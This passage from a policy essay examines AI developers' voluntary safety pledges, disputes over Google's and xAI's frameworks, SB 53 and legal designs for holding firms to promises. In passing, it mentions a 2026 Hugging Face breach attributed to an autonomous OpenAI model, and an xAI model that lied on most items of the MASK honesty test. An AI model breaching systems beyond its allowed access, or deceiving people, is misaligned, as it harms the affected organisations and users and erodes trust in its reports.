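California's attorney general would have to decide whether to take the case to court. His office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Private lawyers have since cited SB 53 in another case. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. The claim is brought under a computer-fraud law, and the complaint cites SB 53 in arguing that the model's autonomy does not excuse the company.

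### Google and xAI

Google faced a similar question that month. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, it re-evaluates a model if an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February it released a new version of Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult reasoning. This version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent.

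When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had also done further safety evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week after the release, it published Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, which is plausible but unproven. If she is right, people used a frontier model for a week while Google cited tests of the previous model.

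Google's clause contains no number, so the company decides what counts as "material". xAI did set a number in August 2025, before SB 53 became law, when it promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for programming. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just under the limit.

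These cases complicate the idea that enforcement makes companies vague. xAI made a precise promise, then disregarded it, or read an exception into it, when no state could fine it for doing so. Its experience also shows why a lawyer might advise against precise numbers once a state can impose fines. Anyone can compare 71.9 with 50, but settling the argument over Google's "material increase" requires information that only Google has.

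Showing that the law changed the wording would require comparing the frameworks OpenAI and Google published before September 2025 with their 2026 editions and finding clauses that had lost a number, a deadline or a firm verb. The disputes of February 2026 concern how the companies applied their frameworks, not changes in their wording. The Midas Project is a party to the OpenAI dispute and chooses which cases to publish, so its list is a poor guide to how often companies keep their promises.

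### New pledges beside binding law

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a new pledge at the White House, together with OpenAI's president, xAI's founder and Donald Trump. IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026) gives its title as the White House Accord on Superintelligence, subtitled Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibility (the administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI). The new pledge is some evidence that developers had not become afraid of making promises, since fear should have led them to make fewer.

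As in 2023, the signatories acknowledged that law might follow, agreeing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". The table compares the accord's four steps, as described in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), with the 2023 commitments.

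| Subject | White House commitments, 2023 | Joint Commitment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Internal and external attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, covering a list of risks that includes weapons, cyberattacks and harm to society | "Robust internal controls" that track sensitive capabilities, such as biology, and whether models meet safety requirements |
| Outside checks | External testers, and rewards for people who report flaws | An independent auditor who assesses whether the controls work |
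| Responsibility within the company | "Empowering" safety teams | A dedicated team, and an independent board committee that reviews the auditor's reports |
| Future law | Promises last until regulation covers substantially the same issues | Codification may make sense over time |

The new pledge is less specific about which dangers to test for but more specific about who does the checking. Wang and colleagues' method would work well on the promises to appoint an auditor and set up a board committee, because an outsider can find out whether a company has done so, but it would not work on the word "robust". Critics quoted in the press objected to the vague language, and the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised them.

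A year after legislators dropped compulsory audits from SB 53, six companies promised audits in a document that explicitly mentioned codification. A company that mainly feared its pledges would become legal minimums should have refused to include audits.

But the signatories risked less than this suggests. The accord's terms for the audits are broad, and the companies' representatives are to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. If Congress copied the accord, every developer would need an auditor, but the developers would still have much influence over what the auditor checked. Congress was also unlikely to copy it soon. Hours before the signing, Trump had promised not to restrict AI, and Duball reports that he continued to oppose federal legislation.

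Other audiences had come to matter more. The Hugging Face breach had alarmed the public, data centres faced opposition from both parties, and the president had asked for the pledge. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told reporters that Trump "has asked us as an industry to step up". A company can find it hard to refuse such a request, even if its lawyers object to the text.

One could learn more from what the companies do with the promise next. Each company covered by SB 53 has to describe its use of outside evaluators in the framework the law requires. If a company writes there that an independent auditor will review its controls, California can enforce that commitment until the company removes it. A company that mentions the auditor only in the accord and in press releases is separating its voluntary promises from its legal ones, much as Anthropic did in December 2025.

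The Dumfries House Principles, which several developers accepted in December 2026, are even weaker evidence of how the companies draft their own pledges. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Negotiations began about two months earlier, after King Charles invited a group to Dumfries House in Scotland. The ten principles are meant to promote "a human-centred approach to the development and application" of AI.

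That aim is much looser than the 2023 promise to test models for particular dangers, and an inspector could not tell whether a company had achieved it. But the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that works on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the framework. It was seeking the agreement of many companies after a royal meeting, so it would probably have chosen broad language even if no country had an AI law. The companies' willingness to sign shows that they will still make general public promises despite SB 53 and the EU's AI Act.

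### Separating the causes

Competition explains why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause at least as well as enforcement does. Gallagher recounts that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". In July 2024, more than a year before SB 53 became law, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns.

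Rapid progress made the same promise more restrictive. A company can promise to pause at a capability that seems ten years away with little effect on its current plans. Once its leaders expect to reach that capability within two years, the promise starts to affect hiring, fundraising and the next model. The revision also partly reflected what Anthropic had learned about which safeguards it could build. Karnofsky stresses this explanation, as one would expect from someone defending the revision, but his examples are specific and some reflect badly on his own earlier advice.

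The influence of politics is harder to judge. Developers wrote the first scaling policies in 2023, when strict regulation looked most likely, and Anthropic loosened its policy after federal interest in regulation had faded. We would expect this timing if firms pledge to forestall laws. But California and New York had just passed their own laws, and Karnofsky says the poor prospects for regulation had been clear for some time when Anthropic revised its policy.

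If competition weakens pledges, the most burdensome promises should weaken, in legal and voluntary documents alike. If fear of enforcement weakens them, companies should also loosen promises that are easy to keep but easy to prove broken. For example, publishing a test report within 30 days takes a developer little effort, so competition would be a poor explanation if companies started to write "promptly" instead. The change of February 2026 looks like a response to competition, because the pause was the most burdensome promise Anthropic had made. The thin compliance framework of December looks more like caution about the law.

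A better test would compare promises about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 covers, with the same companies' promises about privacy, bias and children, which it does not. Suppose a developer's specific promises on catastrophic risk fell from 20 before the law to 12 after it, while those on other subjects fell from 20 to 17. A general loss of enthusiasm would account for three of the eight lost promises on catastrophic risk, leaving five that the law might explain. Rapid progress in AI could still distort the result, because it makes promises about catastrophic risk harder to keep but has little effect on those about privacy.

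Researchers could test whether the law weakened pledges by looking at the smaller developers that SB 53 exempts from publishing a framework, since they face the same technical progress. If their promises on catastrophic risk weakened as much as those of larger developers, the law would not be the main cause. Few exempt developers are at the frontier, so the comparison would rest on a handful of companies, and these may copy the wording of larger ones.

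## Legal designs that change what firms are willing to promise

In December 2025 Anthropic kept its detailed commitments in a document that California could not enforce. This was sensible under a law that penalizes firms for breaking promises but doesn't require any particular promise, and a different law would have given Anthropic reason to write something different.

Suppose an AI developer is writing a pledge to have outsiders test whether each new model can help make biological weapons. It can promise 300 hours of testing, 50 hours, or just "appropriate" testing. The table, which uses invented numbers, shows what the company would owe under four kinds of law.

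| Law | Promises 300 hours | Promises 50 hours | Promises "appropriate" testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-promise law | 300 hours, until it changes its policy | 50 hours, until it changes its policy | Whatever it can defend as appropriate |
| Statutory floor of 200 hours | 200 hours | 200 hours | 200 hours |
| Outside audit of whether the promise is adequate and kept | 300 hours, with a good review | 50 hours, with public criticism | Testing that satisfies the auditor, or public criticism |
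| Reference to a trade body's code, now set at 100 hours | 100 hours, until the trade body changes the code | The same | The same |

### Holding a company to its own words

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that SB 53 would be a poor model for a federal law because it sets no minimum standard. A developer could say, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company that regrets a commitment can drop it by publishing an update. SB 53 also doesn't require a company to reduce the risk if it finds that a model already in use poses a substantial catastrophic risk. Nobody routinely checks compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California can fix such gaps fairly easily, but Congress can take years to amend a law.

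*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the flexibility SB 53 gives companies. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may expose people to serious harm. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so SB 53 lets them design their own practices and requires them to disclose the evidence, which public bodies can check. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

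The two sides disagree less about checking than about minimum standards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which first set out the "trust but verify" approach, also said that transparency alone was not enough. Singer and colleagues accept that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models. Their defence comes partly from one of the approach's designers. Tino Cuéllar co-led the 2025 report, helped write Carnegie's report, and has since joined Anthropic.

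Critics dislike letting companies drop promises easily, but it probably makes companies more willing to make them. Suppose a promise earns goodwill worth 10 but has a 25 percent chance of proving unworkable, in which case keeping it costs 5 a month. If the company can drop it after a month, the expected cost is 1.25. If the law required a year's notice, the expected cost would be 15, more than the goodwill is worth, and a careful company would not make the promise. However, a promise that a company can drop once it becomes inconvenient is also worth less to the public.

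The ratchet effect complicates Carnegie's case for flexibility. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for future policies, so a developer that documents a cheap and effective safeguard shows legislators what they can require of it. That risk became more immediate on 18 November 2026, when California published recommendations under which the state, not the companies, would set baseline standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A developer revising its framework now should assume that the people drafting those standards will read it.

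### A floor with required content

A legal minimum removes the advantage of promising little or nothing. If the law requires 200 hours of testing, a developer must do them whether its policy says "appropriate testing" or doesn't mention testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed, which required "reasonable" safeguards. "Reasonable" is also vague, but a court rather than the developer would have had the final say on its meaning.

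How a legal minimum affects what firms promise depends on what officials base it on. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests that agencies could draw minimum safety measures from best practices that emerge from companies' commitments. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) also recommends that governments build on emerging industry practice while keeping authority over the requirements. Copying from industry in this way would save time, but it gives most firms a reason to promise less and a firm with unusually low costs a reason to promise a lot.

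An agency can weaken both incentives by doing its own research. The FDA tested food labels itself before proposing one, so a company could not count on its own design becoming the rule. Testing AI safeguards is harder because the agency needs access to the most capable models and to people who understand them, so it may end up relying on the companies anyway.

A legal minimum can also lead firms to promise less. A developer that had promised 300 hours of testing might cut it to 200 and advertise that it complies with state standards. Legislators could prevent this by also enforcing the developer's own promise, but that would again give the developer a reason to promise no more than the minimum.

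Established firms gain more from a baseline that binds every firm than from a law that holds each firm to its own promises, because the latter lets a newcomer choose promises it can afford to keep. The governor's office describes the proposed baseline as applying to all AI developers, whereas SB 53 exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. A baseline with expensive tests and no exemption will burden small companies most, but if the requirements vary with a model's capabilities, a small firm with a weak model may have little to do.

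### Auditors who judge the promise

Companies have a reason to promise less when auditors check only whether they kept their promises. The annual audits that legislators removed from SB 53 would have checked only that, so the company that promised 50 hours could have passed easily. If auditors also judge whether 50 hours is enough, a low promise becomes embarrassing, and they can object to a vague one.

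Anthropic proposed something close to this in June 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). An evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would read its unredacted risk report, have access to its most capable models and question the developer. The evaluator would then publish a review of the report's rigour and redactions, and say whether it disagreed with the developer's risk estimate. Two years earlier, Anthropic had said it was not obvious which standards such testing should use.

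Anthropic already publishes risk reports, so complying with this rule would take it less work than a rival starting from nothing. That fits the view that leading firms want their own practices copied into law. But the proposal would also expose Anthropic to published criticism it could not edit, which a company seeking only a competitive advantage would have tried to avoid.

California has begun to build the system but does not yet require anyone to use it. In 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. The July version of SB 813 set up a commission to write two kinds of standards for them, one for minimum compliance with state law and one for systems that substantially exceed it. Under that version, failing a standard did not by itself create liability. The November recommendations would require independent testing throughout training,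 development and deployment.

Some evidence from factories suggests that regular checks make voluntary promises more reliable. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants that had committed to police their own compliance were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

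SB 53 creates roughly the opposite conditions. It requires large developers to write frameworks or face a fine, but gives no official the job of regular inspection. The comparison is loose, because the plants chose to make their commitments and environmental inspectors had established ways of checking them. AI evaluators have far fewer established methods. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that lawmakers were still learning about evaluators' work and its pitfalls.

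Audits also have a fixed cost. If an audit costs $5 million, it takes 1 percent of a company's annual revenue when that revenue is $500 million, but 0.025 percent when it is $20 billion. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed compulsory testing only for models above a threshold of computing power. That would exempt most start-ups, though not one that trains a very large model before it has many customers.

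### A code that its authors can revise

California already has a law that follows an industry's code through each revision. *Health and Safety Code section 119402*, which took effect in July 2005, requires every drug company to have policies for complying with a marketing code written by PhRMA, a trade body for drug makers. The code restricts what companies may give doctors. Whenever PhRMA revises it, companies have six months to update their policies. Each company also sets its own annual dollar limit on gifts to a doctor and publishes a yearly declaration that it complies, so part of the statute holds companies to promises they write themselves.

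The law also covers companies that one would not expect to write such a code, including generic drug makers, wholesalers and distributors, according to Venable's *New California Law Mandates Compliance with OIG Guidance and PhRMA Code* (2004). Holland & Knight (2005) reported that efforts in the Assembly to remove medical device makers had failed. Device makers had their own trade body and code, and an executive at the trade body said that some companies thought they could "potentially follow" that code instead (quoted in The Gray Sheet's *California compliance law*, 2005).

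PhRMA tightened its code after 2005, which suggests that codification does not make trade bodies cautious. In July 2008 it banned branded mugs, pens and notepads and stopped sales staff from taking doctors to restaurants, according to Crowell & Moring's *PhRMA Updates Marketing Code for Interacting with Healthcare Professionals* (2008). The law firm told its clients in California to update their policies to match. PhRMA revised the code again in January 2022, according to Bayer's *California Compliance Information*.

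The statute may even have made the 2008 revision easier. If two companies buy dinners whose effects cancel out, a ban saves both of them money, as long as no outsider keeps buying dinners. California's law discouraged outsiders from doing so. But PhRMA said it banned gifts because they added to public misperceptions about the industry, and it might have written the same text without the statute. One could test this by comparing the revisions to PhRMA's code with those to the device makers' code, which the statute doesn't mention.

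Trade bodies can risk being ambitious and precise in a code like this because they can correct their mistakes. They can also loosen the code, which would loosen California's requirement too. Congress avoided this problem in children's privacy by giving safe-harbour status only to guidelines that the FTC had approved. Australia's banks had even more control than these trade bodies because they could veto state enforcement of any promise in their code.

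AI developers may soon have a code of this kind. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, 2026). They have reportedly modelled it on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026), but a government agency, the SEC, supervises FINRA.

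If a state required every developer to follow the new body's standards, including any later revisions, three companies could raise their competitors' costs without going back to the legislature. Rivals, campaigners and governments have already pushed back against the largest developers' calls for regulation (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026, *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*). A state could keep more control by approving each revision itself. SB 813's commission could do something similar, since under the July version it was to evaluate private developers' standards and review its own at least once a year.

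### Legislating and negotiating

The same voluntary effort can help or harm the public, depending on what the government does next. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) models a firm that first decides how much pollution to cut on its own. A regulator acting in the public interest then tries to negotiate a target with the firm. If the talks fail, the regulator asks the legislature for a law, which is more likely to pass the more effort the regulator puts into the case. Any cuts the firm has already made reduce what a law would add, so the regulator makes less effort and the law becomes less likely.

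The table uses an invented example. Each unit of pollution control is worth 20 to the public, and *q* units cost the firm *q*², so the best level is 10 units. Getting the law passed with probability *p* costs the regulator 100*p*². The regulator negotiates well enough to get the highest target that the firm would accept to avoid the risk of a law. The net benefit is the public's benefit minus the costs to the firm and the regulator.

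| What the firm does first | Chance of a law if the regulator seeks one | Net benefit if the regulator can only legislate | Target if they negotiate | Net benefit if they negotiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 25 | 7.1 units | 91 |
| Cuts 3.5 units | 21% | 62 | 5.5 units | 80 |

When the regulator can only legislate, the firm's early action helps, because the regulator spends less on lobbying and the public keeps the 3.5 units if the bill fails. In a negotiation, the law is only a threat, and early action weakens it, so the regulator has to settle for 5.5 units instead of 7.1.

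Negotiation still serves the public better than legislation in this example, but only because the regulator bargains well. With a weak regulator, the public would be better off if the law ruled out negotiated agreements. The harm from early action also depends on the regulator being able to change the chance that a law passes. If it can influence only how strict the law is, early action makes no difference to public welfare.

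California has mostly legislated on frontier AI, while the White House has negotiated. In the model, a framework that a developer publishes early could therefore benefit the public where California legislates, but weaken the federal government's bargaining position where the White House negotiates. The second effect is probably small now. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) describes the administration's approach as hands-off, so developers face little federal threat that a framework could weaken. The model also assumes that a firm can't undo its early effort, but a developer can rewrite its framework.

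### Credit for early action

Some laws unintentionally penalize companies that act early. Suppose a statute requires every developer to halve the rate at which its models give dangerous help in a standard test, starting from last year's rate. A company that has already cut its rate from 8 per 1,000 attempts to 4 must now reach 2, while a rival still at 8 need only reach 4. A company that expects such a law therefore has a reason to wait. If the law instead requires both companies to halve the earlier rate of 8, the first already complies and has lost nothing by acting early. The Bush administration's promise to credit early cuts in greenhouse gases followed this principle.

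This kind of credit removes one reason for companies to hold back, but it also rewards them for things they would have done anyway. If a government gives five developers relief worth 10 each, and three of them would have acted without it, the government spends 50 to get two additional promises, or 25 each. It is hard to tell which companies would have acted anyway. For example, there are doubts about which companies would have cut emissions without the EPA's 33/50 programme.

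A government can limit the waste by crediting only what companies do after it announces the scheme, but then companies that acted earlier get no credit, and the rest have a reason to wait for the announcement. An earlier starting date treats the companies that acted first fairly, but it favours established developers over a company founded last year, which has no early record.
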